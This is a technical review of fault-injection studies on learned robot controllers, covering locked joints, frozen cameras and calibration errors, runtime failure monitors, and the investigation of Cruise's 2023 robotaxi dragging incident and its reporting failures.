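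The corrupted plans account for the whole difference between the planners' overall success rates of 64 and 44 percent. Joy's fault deletes fields from the plan's text or cuts the text short, so it could not affect the script, which never writes its plan as text. The result shows that the text format is fragile, but it is not a fair comparison of planning ability.

The fault also seems to have occurred more often than intended. At the weakest setting, it should have had a 46 percent chance of corrupting each plan, but all five of the language model's runs failed. At the intended rate, that would happen only about 2 percent of the time.

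**The sensor delay never exceeded 0.5 s.** Joy requested delays of about 0.6, 1.0 and 1.5 s, but the simulation had been running for only 0.5 s when the planner received its observation, so no older data existed. By then the block had dropped 2.5 cm onto the table. The gripper could tolerate an error of about 3.5 cm, so every run succeeded. The three settings were therefore effectively the same test, on a block that had stopped moving. If the block were on a conveyor moving at 0.2 m/s, it would be 10 cm from its reported position after a 0.5 s delay, which is more than the gripper could tolerate.

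**Each planner had only five runs for each fault at each strength.** Three successes in five are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 23 to 88 percent, according to Joy's margins of error. For targets out of reach, the five runs in each group had the same placement error, so they amount to one run repeated five times.

Controllers with equal task success also differed in safety. When targets were out of reach, Joy's software logged safety incidents at all three settings with the language model, but only at the strongest setting with the script. Joy set the software to count a collision only above 3,000 N, roughly the weight of 300 kg, because normal gripping in the simulator already produced 2,000 to 2,600 N. A blow that would badly injure a person could therefore go unrecorded.

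Even so, this is the only one of the five studies in which a monitor triggered a fail-safe response. The text check rejected the language model's corrupted plans, and the arm did not move in any of those 15 runs. These runs would pass a drill whose written response is "do not move on a damaged plan", though they would fail a performance test. The check would still accept a complete plan that sends the arm to the wrong place.

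### Locked and stiff joints

Jo and colleagues tested two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop robotics tasks. The simulated arm has seven joints, numbered from 0 at the base to 6 at the wrist. They impaired one joint at a time by locking it, restricting its range or increasing its friction.

Without faults, π0.5 completed 96.6 percent of its tasks. With one joint locked, it averaged 48.4 percent, but the average conceals large differences between joints:

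| Locked joint | π0.5 alone | π0.5 with J-PARC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4% | 72.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 56.1% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| 4 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 5 | 86.9% | 91.2% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| Average | 48.4% | 55.2% |

Locking joint 1 mainly prevents vertical movement, which makes many of the tasks impossible. Extra friction leaves every position within reach, yet π0.5 averaged only 55.1 percent success at the highest friction setting. The arm moves less than commanded, so the next camera image shows a situation slightly different from those in the model's training, and the errors build up. When the researchers locked a joint for a while and then released it, success was lower the longer the lock had lasted, even though the arm was working normally again.

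Two existing remedies did not help. A version of π0.5 that other researchers had trained to cope with disturbed images, instructions and commands averaged 47.5 percent with a locked joint. A standard calculation that finds a new way to reach each target without the locked joint averaged 46.8 percent, even though the researchers specified which joint had failed. The calculation corrects each step separately, so small errors can still accumulate over a run.

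The researchers' own remedy, J-PARC, leaves the original model unchanged and corrects its commands in three steps:

1. A small network reads how the joints have moved over the last few steps and produces an estimate of the fault.
2. A second network combines this estimate with the arm's current state, its recent history and the model's next commands, and calculates a correction.
3. The software adds the correction to the commanded movement of the gripper in three directions. It leaves the gripper's rotation and grip alone.

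To train the second network, the researchers paired each run that had a locked joint with a fault-free run from the same starting position. If the faulty arm strayed too far from the fault-free path, they trained the network to output the movement that would bring it back.

J-PARC raised average success under locked joints by about seven percentage points. It also raised success under the highest friction from 55.1 to 59.2 percent, although its training included only locked joints. The averages treat all seven joints as equally likely to fail. If joints 1 and 3 failed twice as often as the others, the 55.2 percent average would drop to about 44 percent.

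The researchers also kept joint 4 or 5 of a physical WidowX arm locked while it moved a bowl. π0.5 failed in every trial on its own but succeeded in most with J-PARC. They left out the other joints because locking them could damage the robot or made the task nearly impossible. The physical test covers two of the joints whose failure mattered least in the simulator.

J-PARC's first network learned to recognise whether a joint is faulty and which one, so it serves as a kind of monitor, but J-PARC has no fallback. With joint 1 locked, the arm keeps attempting the task and never succeeds. A designer could use the network's fault estimate to choose a response, such as continuing when joint 5 locks and stopping when joint 1 does. Jo and colleagues measured only task success, so their results do not show whether the corrected arm hits things more or less often.

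### Other robots that carry on with a fault

*CAPABLE* (Khoshnazar, Dehghani Tezerjani and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs less information in training. It estimates how much of each commanded movement every joint actually performs, and it is trained without being told which joint is faulty. All the joints share one estimating network, so what it learns from one broken joint can apply to another. The researchers never broke joint 2 in training, but when they locked it in testing, the method raised success on 28 LIBERO tasks from 24.8 to 59.3 percent. These figures exclude 12 other tasks, which the researchers dropped either because the original model was unreliable on them without a fault or because the training faults left too little to learn from.

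Khoshnazar and colleagues also demonstrated recovery on a physical Franka Panda arm while software held a joint in place. They note that the usual practice is to halt a faulty robot, which is safe but leaves it idle for a long time if repairs are slow or the robot is hard to reach, as in space. Their method suits those cases better than a factory, where a technician can reach the arm in minutes.

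Software faults are also the usual substitute for real damage on robot hands. In *Residual Fault Adaptation for Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation Under Runtime Joint Faults*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 16-joint hand to keep rotating an object after one joint's commands went wrong. They simulated locking, a reduced range, lost or weak commands, delays and a constant offset, and also injected faults in software on the physical hand. They point out that these software faults only approximate a broken motor. Their "locked" joint, for example, is a motor that receives an unchanging position command. Unlike a seized gearbox, it still uses power and gives way slightly under load.

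A legged robot cannot simply switch off, so its fallback may include moving with a broken joint. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) reports tests on Kyon, a 68 kg four-legged robot, in which one joint lost all power while the robot was moving. The controller had learned to change the timing of its steps in response. The physical tests took place on flat ground, and the uneven ground was simulated. *FT-WBC* (2026) describes a legged robot with an arm, trained with weakened joints and then tested in simulation with locked ones. It survived an average of 91.1 percent of runs across six kinds of lock. A version without an explicit estimate of the fault followed commands noticeably worse.

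### Black and frozen cameras

Suh and colleagues tested π0.5 and a second model, GR00T, on LIBERO with one camera watching the scene and another on the arm's wrist. Black images and frozen images each caused most runs to fail, but in different ways. The table shows results for π0.5 on one group of tasks, with 150 runs per condition and the wrist camera failing from the start.

| Measure | Working camera | Black image | Frozen image |
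|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 95.3% | 21.3% | 0% |
| Time steps in which the arm touched something other than its target | 2.0% | 1.4% | 19.5% |
| Runs that moved another object more than 2 cm | 2.0% | 5.3% | 42.7% |
| Runs with a sustained force above 100 N | 0% | 0% | 36.0% |
| Runs in which a joint exceeded its speed limit | 0% | 0% | 38.0% |

The models generally make smaller movements when an image is black, which may explain why the arm collides less. When an image is frozen, the model keeps acting on an outdated scene.

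A black image is not always safer than a frozen one. When the wrist camera failed after the gripper had closed on an object, the arm dropped the object more often if the image went black than if it froze. Failures this late reduced task success much less than earlier ones, however, and π0.5 still succeeded in 77.3 percent of runs when the wrist image went black at this stage.

Proprioception, the arm's sense of its own position, was an important backup. Suh and colleagues trained π0.5 and GR00T with and without it. When the wrist image went black after the gripper had closed, π0.5 dropped its object in 4.0 percent of runs with proprioception and 28.7 percent without it. For GR00T, the figures were 6.7 and 42.7 percent.

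The physical tests used a WidowX arm that had to put a block in a bowl, with ten trials per condition. With proprioception, π0.5 succeeded in all ten trials with working cameras, nine with a black scene camera, five with a frozen scene camera and none with either fault in the wrist camera. Without proprioception, it failed every trial with a faulty scene camera. Wrist camera faults sharply reduced success in the simulator too, but there π0.5 had succeeded less often with a frozen scene camera (2.7 percent) than with a black wrist camera (21.3 percent), the reverse of the result on the real arm. Ten trials per condition are too few to give precise rates. At 95 percent confidence, nine successes in ten trials show only that the true success rate is at least about 61 percent. Freezing a camera had also pushed the simulated arm closer to its joint limits, but it did not do so consistently on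 the real arm.

Suh and colleagues tried two remedies, and each reduced some kinds of harm but increased others. In the first, they replaced one camera's image with a black one in a fifth of the training examples. Success with a frozen scene camera rose from 2.7 to 53.0 percent, although the training contained no frozen images. But in the version without proprioception, training with black wrist-camera images raised unwanted contact from 5.9 to 10.0 percent of time steps when that camera froze.

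The second remedy, which needs no retraining, replaces the faulty camera's data inside the model with an average calculated from normal training images. When the scene camera's image was black, this raised π0.5's success from 22.7 to 64.7 percent, but the share of runs that disturbed another object also rose, from 6.7 to 13.3 percent. A team that measured only task success would have missed this increase. The remedy also needs a monitor to detect which camera is faulty before the software can replace its data.

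### Faults that the camera cannot see

Cui and colleagues kept the LIBERO tasks the same and changed 11 properties of the robot's hardware, one at a time and at five levels of severity. They tested nine models in a total of 881,500 simulated runs. Only the smallest changes had little effect. For the eight models that could attempt every group of tasks, average success fell from 93.2 percent on the normal setup to 76.7 percent at the middle level and 50.9 percent at the highest.

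Moving the scene camera lowered average success the most at the middle level, to 44.8 percent. A comparison of OpenVLA-OFT and OFT-Plus shows that training on altered images helps with this kind of change. OFT-Plus has the same architecture but was trained further on varied scenes and camera views. The table gives average success over all five levels for these two models and for X-VLA, which issues its commands in a different form.

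| Change to the robot | OpenVLA-OFT | OFT-Plus | X-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 97.0% | 97.6% |
| Scene camera moved | 59.0% | 78.7% | 29.5% |
| Scene camera turned | 70.1% | 86.7% | 32.9% |
| Calibration between camera and arm rotated | 67.3% | 66.3% | 96.8% |
| Control loop at the wrong speed | 66.1% | 65.3% | 55.7% |

The extra training used unusual images, so it made no real difference to the last two faults, where the camera image looks normal before the arm moves. If the calibration is 10 degrees off, for example, a command to move 30 cm forward leaves the gripper about 5 cm from the intended point.

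The calibration fault barely affected X-VLA. Its commands specify the position that the gripper should reach, whereas OpenVLA-OFT's specify a change from the current position. Cui and colleagues suggest that a fixed goal lets the arm keep correcting the remaining error, while errors in relative movements can add up. X-VLA was also the weakest of the three models when the camera moved, so the choice between them depends on which fault is more likely on a given robot.

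**Errors in the arm's reported position could do more harm when they also reached the low-level controller.** Cui and colleagues added noise to the position that the models received, at five levels up to about 5 cm. Success averaged 92.4 percent over the five levels, compared with 93.2 percent on the normal setup. The low-level controller, which moves the joints, still had the true position. When that controller also received a noisy position, OpenVLA-OFT's success on one group of tasks fell from 96 to 47 percent with an error of 2 cm. On a real arm, one joint sensor may well feed both the model and the controller. Injecting the fault only into the model's input would then reproduce only part of the fault, as Boeing's tests did.

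The noise result also depends on working cameras. Suh and colleagues found that models rely much more on the arm's reported position when a camera fails. A fault in that reading could go unnoticed until a camera also fails, so it makes sense to drill the two faults together.

Cui and colleagues tested one simulated arm, changed one property per run and measured only task success. The changes lasted for the whole run, so they represent a bumped camera or worn gripper pads better than a part that breaks halfway through a task.

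### Detecting a fault while the robot is running

A monitor and a fallback can greatly change what happens when a robot's camera freezes. *ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added both to π0, an earlier relative of π0.5, without retraining it. The software predicts how the camera image should change from the arm's joint positions and recent commands. If the arm moves and the image does not, the camera data is probably old. If the images are late but still arriving, the software shifts them to match the arm's current position and checks the resulting commands before the arm follows them. If the images have stopped changing for good, it suppresses the arm's movement and ends the run, while the gripper keeps its last command.

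Yu and colleagues froze both cameras in 2,000 simulated LIBERO runs per method. The first two rows below show results for the model alone and for a simpler monitor that stops the arm when frames are too old or repeat.

| Method | Finished the task | Stopped safely in time | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 alone | 3.05% | 0% | 96.95% |
| Simple monitor | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| ActFovea | 0% | 100% | 0% |

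For this fault only, no failures in 2,000 independent runs would put the true failure rate below about 0.15 percent, but the runs covered just 40 tasks. After the software detected the freeze, ActFovea's arm took two more small steps on average. A version without the fallback took about 259, so detection alone achieves little.

The simple monitor held the arm still for most of each run, but it never moved to a final safe state, so the researchers counted all its runs as unprotected. A drill might score it more generously, because holding still is often the right response. More seriously, when images arrived three frames late throughout the run, the delay kept triggering the monitor and the arm never finished a task. π0 alone succeeded in 76.2 percent of those runs, and ActFovea raised that to 86.0 percent. Without any fault, ActFovea left task success almost unchanged, so its safety gains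 do not seem to come from constant needless stops.

These are the strongest fail-safe results for a learned robot controller among the studies here, but a drill would need to check more. The two steps are counted from detection, so they exclude the time the software took to notice the freeze. Stopping "safely" means the arm stopped moving within set limits, and Yu and colleagues do not guarantee that it avoids a collision. They also froze both cameras permanently. A single frozen camera, as in Suh and colleagues' tests, or one that repeatedly freezes and recovers could be harder to detect.

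Other monitors look for signs that the robot is about to fail, whatever the cause. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) defines the problem formally. The monitor calculates a score *s* from the robot's observations and actions so far, and raises an alarm when *s* first exceeds a threshold δ. A lower threshold gives earlier alarms but more false ones. If the score never exceeds the threshold, the detection time is recorded as infinite, which keeps missed failures in the records.

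In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) add prediction to a failure monitor. One network learns from successful and failed runs to recognise trouble in the current images. Another predicts what the robot's next action will lead to, so the monitor can raise an alarm before the arm moves. They tested the monitor in simulation and on real robots.

Both monitors predict whether the robot will complete its task, so even a perfect one would not raise an alarm during an unsafe success, such as the 82 in *EAST*'s main experiment. A monitor meant to protect people needs to be trained on runs labelled for safety as well as success, and a drill should include faults that leave the task achievable.

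## Investigating an incident

Investigators start with an outcome and work back to the faults from whatever the machine and the people near it recorded, whereas in a drill the fault is known from the start. One of the best-documented examples is the collision of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, when a driverless Cruise car ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 m while pulling over. Cruise (2024) published two outside reviews, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Together they show how much depends on what people do in the first few hours.

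### The order of work

The first four steps overlap, and a small team may have to do them all at once.

1. Make people and the machine safe. Free and treat anyone who is hurt, and make sure the machine cannot move again. In San Francisco, emergency crews repeatedly told Cruise's remote staff to keep the car where it was. If possible, immobilise the machine without cutting power to its computer, which may hold recent data that it has not yet saved.
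2. Decide whether to ground similar machines.
3. Preserve the logs, the software versions and the scene.
4. Notify the authorities.
5. Build a timeline from several sources and put them all on one clock.
6. Look for causes and test them.
7. Write the findings. Give the evidence for each one, say how sure the investigators are, and list what they could not establish.

Whether to ground other machines depends on what they share with the one that failed. If a bracket snapped on one warehouse robot, the team should inspect the others. If the robot's software commanded a dangerous movement, every robot running that software could do the same, and the team should stop them or switch off that movement. Cruise kept its cars on the road for three weeks after the collision, until California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended its driverless permit on 24 October. About a month after the collision,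 it recalled all 950 cars to update their software, Newsday reports. Within a day or so of the collision, it could have disabled the feature that made cars pull over automatically after a crash, and investigated the rest later.

### What to preserve

| Evidence | What it can show | How teams lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw camera, lidar and sound recordings | What was there to detect | The machine overwrites them |
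| Tracked objects, alarms and chosen responses | What the software registered | Nobody set it up to log them |
| Commands, wheel speeds, joint positions and forces | What the machine did | Records too coarse or on different clocks |
| Software, model weights, map and settings | Whether a replay uses the same system | An overnight update replaces them |
| Remote staff's screens, calls and messages | What people knew, and when | Automatic deletion, staff who leave |
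| The machine and the scene | Marks, damage, distances | Cleaning and repair |
| First accounts from witnesses | What people noticed at the time | Witnesses watch the video first |

Before anyone analyses the data, someone should copy it and calculate a cryptographic hash of the copy, a short code that changes if any bit of the copy changes. Investigators can later use the hash to prove that nobody altered the evidence.

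A robot cannot store all its sensor data. Three small cameras (640 × 480 pixels, 30 frames a second) produce about 83 MB of uncompressed data each second, or 300 GB an hour. Most machines therefore hold the last minute or so of data and save it permanently only when an event triggers a save. As a result, they lose the data from near misses and from any collision they fail to detect.

The recorders in ordinary American cars save data only when an airbag deploys or the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 0.15 s. Exponent reports that the Cruise car's deceleration peaked at 1.17 g, which would change its speed by about 6 km/h in that time, so an ordinary recorder would probably have saved nothing, even though a wheel had run over someone. These recorders also store speed and braking but not what a driving system detected. The event log that the EU requires for driverless vehicles is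 better suited to investigating incidents, but its timestamps may be off by a second, and the Cruise car stood still for only a twentieth of a second before it moved again.

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots. It would continuously record a robot's timestamped sensor readings, movements and internal decisions so that investigators could find out why it acted as it did. Winfield and colleagues later drafted an open standard for robots that deal with the public, but no general law requires such a recorder. The proposal works best for robots that make decisions in separate, readable steps. A vision-language-action model may have no separate decisions to record, so its recorder has to store the images, the instruction, the commands and the exact model version, and investigators have to reconstruct the rest by running the model again.

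### Whom to tell, and by when

In the United States, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the reporting duties for vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance. It was issued in April 2025, took effect that June, and runs until April 2028. Under the version in force when the Cruise car hit the pedestrian, the first report was due within a day and an update on the tenth day.

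| Duty | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, serious crashes | Automation was on within 30 s before the crash, and somebody died or went to hospital, a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user, an airbag deployed, or (for automated driving) a vehicle needed towing | Five calendar days after the company learns of it |
| NHTSA, lesser crashes (automated driving only) | Damage probably above $1,000, or less if the vehicle hit something or was the only one involved | 15th of the following month |
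| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk AI system | Generally 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the gravest disruptions |
| US workplace rules | A worker dies | 8 hours |
| US workplace rules | A worker is admitted to hospital, or loses an eye or part of a limb | 24 hours |

NHTSA's reporting period starts when a company receives any notice of a crash, including an unverified news report. If the company learns something materially new about a serious crash, it must update its report by the 15th of the next month. Penalties can reach $27,874 a day for each violation, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

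The order has gaps that limit what others can learn from incidents. It covers only physical impacts, so Waymo's long stops during the San Francisco blackout would not require a report on their own. Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep the written narrative confidential, even though the narrative is usually the most useful part for other companies.

Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the European Union's reporting duty for the first AI systems in regulated products. But in July 2026 the EU postponed Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, of the AI Act, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Those sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. The reporting duty is in Article 73, which belongs to a later chapter,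 so it is formally in force. But the postponed sections define high-risk systems, and until they apply a company could argue that it has nothing to report. The Commission had still not published its final guidance on these reports by mid-2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

Article 73 probably won't apply to most robots. The July amendment moved machinery from Section A of the Act's Annex I to Section B, where fewer duties apply, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Section B does not include the duty to report serious incidents. Cars and aircraft were already in Section B, and driverless cars have reporting duties under their own approval rules. Makers of industrial robots must still meet the general safety requirements of machinery law, according to EUROGIP, a French body that follows European workplace-safety rules.

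Under Article 73, a company must tell the authorities before it changes the system in a way that could affect a later search for causes. Every investigator could adopt this rule. For a learned model, it rules out a quick retraining until then.

If a robot injures a worker, the employer reports the injury like any other workplace accident. The American deadlines in the table come from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which has no standard specifically for robots. British employers must report any injury that keeps a worker from normal duties for more than seven days. A near miss, such as a robot swinging through the spot where a worker stood a second earlier, usually triggers no report, although it may have the same cause as a fatal accident.

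### The Cruise collision

The Cruise car, with nobody on board, was waiting at a red light beside a human-driven Nissan. Both set off when the light turned green, and a woman then began to cross the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines of the two reviews. The times below are in seconds from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

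| Time | What happened | What the car's software did |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | She crosses the Cruise car's lane | Predicts that she will be clear in time and accelerates from 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane, blocked by oncoming traffic | Tracks both but does not consider that they might collide |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | Continues at 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.5 m ahead | Speeds up slightly |
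| −0.25 | | Detects an unidentified obstacle and starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph | Registers a collision on the car's side |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | |
| 1.78 | The car stops | |
| 1.83 | The car moves off with her underneath | Starts to pull over |
| 5.8 | Her legs hold back a rear wheel | Registers a fault in the car and starts to stop |
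| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, 6 m further on | |

Two mistakes made the car move again. The software used its most recent tracking data to work out where the car had been hit. Just before the impact, the lidars supplying this data detected only the woman's raised leg, and the software placed her beside the car. It was designed to respond to a side impact by moving the car to the outermost lane, out of the traffic, whereas after a frontal impact it would have made an emergency stop and kept the car there.

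The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not classify the place as a proper stopping point and the car drove on, reaching 7.7 mph. Koopman notes that it might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 m) if resistance from the woman's body had not disrupted its wheel-speed readings.

Exponent found no failed hardware and no software faults that could have contributed. Safety engineers would still call the wrong map label a fault, one that lay dormant until a collision happened at that spot. The design also had no way to recognise a person under the car. A drill that broke one component at a time would have missed both weaknesses.

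The reviewers and Koopman disagree about whether the car could have avoided hitting her. She landed in its lane 0.78 s before the impact, and Exponent calculated that the car needed to start braking by then to avoid her. It also estimated that people need 2 to 3 s to react to an unexpected hazard at night and more than 1 s to brake, so a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too. Exponent concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted when the Nissan struck her. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with its calculation, because the Nissan struck her 2.1 s before the car needed to start braking.

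Koopman argues that the car had several warnings. It had tracked a woman stuck in a live lane, and its camera had recorded the Nissan hitting her, yet it behaved as if she were no longer there. He adds that it had accelerated while she was crossing its lane, although California requires drivers to slow down for people in a crosswalk. Companies promote driverless cars partly on their fast reactions, so matching an ordinary driver is a low standard here.

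There is little disagreement about the dragging. Exponent accepts that an attentive driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. Koopman thinks the car should at least have needed approval from remote staff before moving again. He adds that a "minimal risk condition" is only a stable stop, which may not be the least risky option in the situation. In San Francisco, the safest place for the car was where it had first stopped.

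### Three ways to look for causes

Investigators use several methods to get from a timeline to causes, and the choice of method affects which causes they find. Here are three of them applied to the dragging.

In the **five whys** method, which Toyota made popular, the team asks why something happened, then why that happened, and so on until the answer is something it can fix.

1. Why did the car drag the woman? It pulled over while she was underneath.
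2. Why did it pull over? The software had registered a side collision.
3. Why a side collision? The software's last position for her was beside the car.
4. Why was that position wrong? The lidars could see only her leg.
5. Why only her leg? The car's own body blocked their view of the area next to the bumper.

The obvious remedy is a sensor that covers that area. But someone could also truthfully answer the second question with "the map showed that the car was not at the edge of the road", and the remedy would then be a better map. The method takes an hour and suits small incidents, but it follows only one chain of causes and depends heavily on who is answering.

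**Fault tree.** Here investigators list the conditions that had to hold together. If · means "and" and + means "or", then

dragging = *T* · *S* · (*M* + *N*) · *U* · *H*

*T* means that a person is trapped under the car, and *S* means that the software has registered a side collision. *M* means that the map wrongly shows the car away from the outermost edge, and *N* means that the car really is away from that edge. *U* means that nothing detects the person, and *H* means that the car may move without human approval.

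In San Francisco, *M* was true and *N* was false. Correcting the map would probably have prevented this accident, but the same collision in a middle lane would make *N* true, and the car would still pull over. Removing *S*, *U* or *H* protects people in both cases. The five whys method does not show this difference. But a fault tree is poorly suited to conditions that are not simply true or false, such as a rushed management meeting.

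**Causal analysis based on system theory (CAST).** Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed CAST from the same ideas as STPA, the method for finding unsafe commands. Investigators draw up everyone and everything that controlled the hazard. For each, they ask what it was supposed to do, what information it had, and why its action seemed right at the time. They then look for weaknesses in how the parts communicate. A short version for Cruise might look like this:

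| Who or what | What it had to go on | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| The car's software | A side impact and a wrong map | Any check for a person underneath |
| Remote assistance staff | Live video and sound within 5 s | Time to act, since the car was already moving |
| A contractor at the scene | Blood two to three car lengths from where the car stopped | A quick route to those in charge |
| Cruise's managers | Press reports that wrongly blamed only their car | A full account of the collision |
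| Regulators | A partial briefing and an incomplete report | The dragging |

CAST connects the dragging with the disclosure failure that followed, because both involved decisions based on wrong information when better information was available nearby. It is the slowest of the three methods, and it does not rank causes or give probabilities. A sensible plan is to use five whys for minor events, a fault tree when choosing technical barriers and new drills, and CAST when somebody was badly hurt or the organisation's response went wrong.

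### Testing a suspected cause

Each method yields a suspicion, and investigators can test it by changing the suspected cause and running the event again. In a log replay, engineers feed the recorded sensor data into the same version of the software and check that it gives the same outputs. They then change one thing at a time. Exponent's account of Cruise's software implies these results:

| | Software registers a side collision | Software registers a frontal collision |
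|---|---|---|
| Wrong map label | Car pulls over, as it did | Emergency stop |
| Correct map label | Car stays, because it is already at the edge | Emergency stop |
| Correct map, car in a middle lane | Car pulls over | Emergency stop |

If the car moved in the middle row, the explanation would be incomplete. Engineers can also use fault injection to test the suspicion in the other direction, by putting the wrong label into the map of a different street, staging the collision in a simulator, and seeing whether the car pulls over there too. They should also hide a dummy from the lidars, because forcing the software to register a side collision would not show why it made that mistake.

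Replay is no longer accurate once the software does something different from what it did in the incident, because the recording doesn't show what the cameras would have seen from the car's new position. Replay can therefore test the side-collision finding, which depended only on data up to the impact. Working out whether earlier braking would have saved the woman requires a simulator, and the answer depends on its models of tyres, brakes and a falling body.

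Learned models add further difficulties:

- The model may not give the same output twice. Small differences in how a graphics chip rounds numbers, or in when messages arrive, can change a borderline result.
- Investigators may not be able to say why the model responded as it did, even if they can reproduce the response every time. Cruise's investigators had an advantage here, because the step from "side collision" to "pull over" was a design choice that they could read.
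- An edited input, such as an image with the pedestrian painted out, may look unlike anything in the model's training, so a changed response may be a reaction to the editing.
- A retrained model differs in many ways at once. If it passes the replay, the new training may have fixed the cause or merely changed the outcome of this one case.

Investigators can partly deal with the first problem by replaying the event many times with realistic sensor noise. Suppose a learned controller hits a worker. If the mistake returns in 30 of 200 replays, it is an ordinary weakness, and the team should expect it again. If it never returns, the team still can't rule out a suspected cause, because the mistake's true rate under those conditions could be as high as 1.5 percent, or the replay may lack whatever caused it, such as a message that arrived late.

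### How Cruise failed to disclose the dragging

Cruise had the evidence within minutes, but the evidence took hours to reach the people who needed it. The car sent a three-second video of the impact to remote assistance staff in Arizona, who connected to the car while it was still pulling over. One of them had seen and heard the bumps, according to notes from interviews Cruise held more than a week later. A contractor at the scene took more than 100 photos and videos, some showing a trail of blood. He was told to bring in his phone instead of posting the files on the usual channel, and he thought this was to protect the woman's privacy.

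The full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., less than five hours after the collision, but Cruise's system didn't notify staff until all the other data had arrived at 6:28 a.m. Meanwhile, an engineer had worked out from the remote assistance data that the car had dragged the pedestrian, and posted this to colleagues at 3:45 a.m. Cruise had an incident-response playbook, but at least one employee told Quinn Emanuel that the team abandoned it because it was too laborious. A tabletop exercise might have exposed that problem before a real incident.

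Senior managers spent the night trying to correct news stories that blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan. Their first statement to the press omitted the dragging because they did not yet know of it. By the morning of 3 October more than 100 employees knew, but the company still did not correct the public account.

That day Cruise briefed NHTSA, the DMV and city officials. Its staff planned to play the full video and answer questions, but not to bring up the dragging themselves. Quinn Emanuel found that connection problems probably kept officials from seeing the video properly in three of the meetings. In the NHTSA meeting, the video cut out before the car moved again. Cruise sent the agency the complete video early that afternoon but didn't point out what it showed.

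The paralegal who drafted Cruise's one-day report to NHTSA did not know that the car had dragged the pedestrian, and the colleagues who approved the report did not add this. A week later he asked on the company's chat system for updates on the incident and on the pedestrian. A colleague replied that there was no news, meaning about the pedestrian's medical condition. The paralegal thought this answered both questions and reported to NHTSA that nothing had changed. Cruise first described the dragging in a written report to the agency on 3 November, after General Motors, its main owner, became involved.

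In its suspension order, the DMV accused Cruise of not disclosing the dragging. In September 2024, NHTSA's *Consent Order* required a $1.5 million penalty, a plan for better reporting and two years of regular reports on Cruise's operations. Cruise had reviewed its earlier crash reports and found four more that lacked necessary details. In November 2024, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000, and prosecutors will drop the charge if the company complies with the agreement for three years.

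The fines were small for a company of that size, but the loss of trust was considerable. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and cut 24 percent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

### Independence, blame and the law

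Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. Its report is harsh on Cruise's leaders, but its clients were Cruise and General Motors. Smith (2024), a law professor, noted that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length and contains nothing about General Motors' own. Quinn Emanuel also did not interview the regulators, and it concluded that the evidence so far did not establish an intention to mislead them. Ten months later Cruise admitted the criminal charge. The admission does not prove the law firm wrong, since a company may accept a charge partly to end the case, but it is a good reason not to rely on a review that the company commissioned.

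Quinn Emanuel's review also did not examine safety engineering, and Exponent's did not examine Cruise's safety systems or culture. Exponent relied on data, documents and software tools from Cruise, and the public version of its report has long redacted passages. Koopman therefore had to draw his safety lessons from two reports written for other purposes.

In aviation, a separate public body investigates accidents. In the United States, this is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which does not write the rules or certify aircraft. Manufacturers take part in its investigations because they know their machines best, but the board's own staff analyse the evidence and write the findings. Under international rules, the purpose of these investigations is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. American law also keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, so that companies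 face less legal risk by taking part.

No-blame reporting extends the idea to events in which nobody was hurt. Since 1976 American pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA. If they do so within ten days, the FAA generally does not penalise an unintentional violation. People who expect punishment tend to keep quiet about near misses, which could have warned others of a problem before it hurt anyone.

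Cruise's experience suggests that a company can lose a lot of evidence when its staff have no reason to help. Quinn Emanuel learned of the two remote assistants whose accounts appear in the notes only after Cruise's mass layoffs. One declined to talk and the other did not respond. It also could not interview four of the contractors who had been at the scene. A company should interview witnesses before it reorganises their department.

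The case for legal accountability is nevertheless strong. Regulators decide whether a fleet may stay on the road, and they rely on companies for the facts. If a company can leave out the worst part of an accident when reporting it, without penalty, honest companies are at a disadvantage and the public is at risk. Injured people also need to establish who was responsible, which a no-blame inquiry deliberately avoids.

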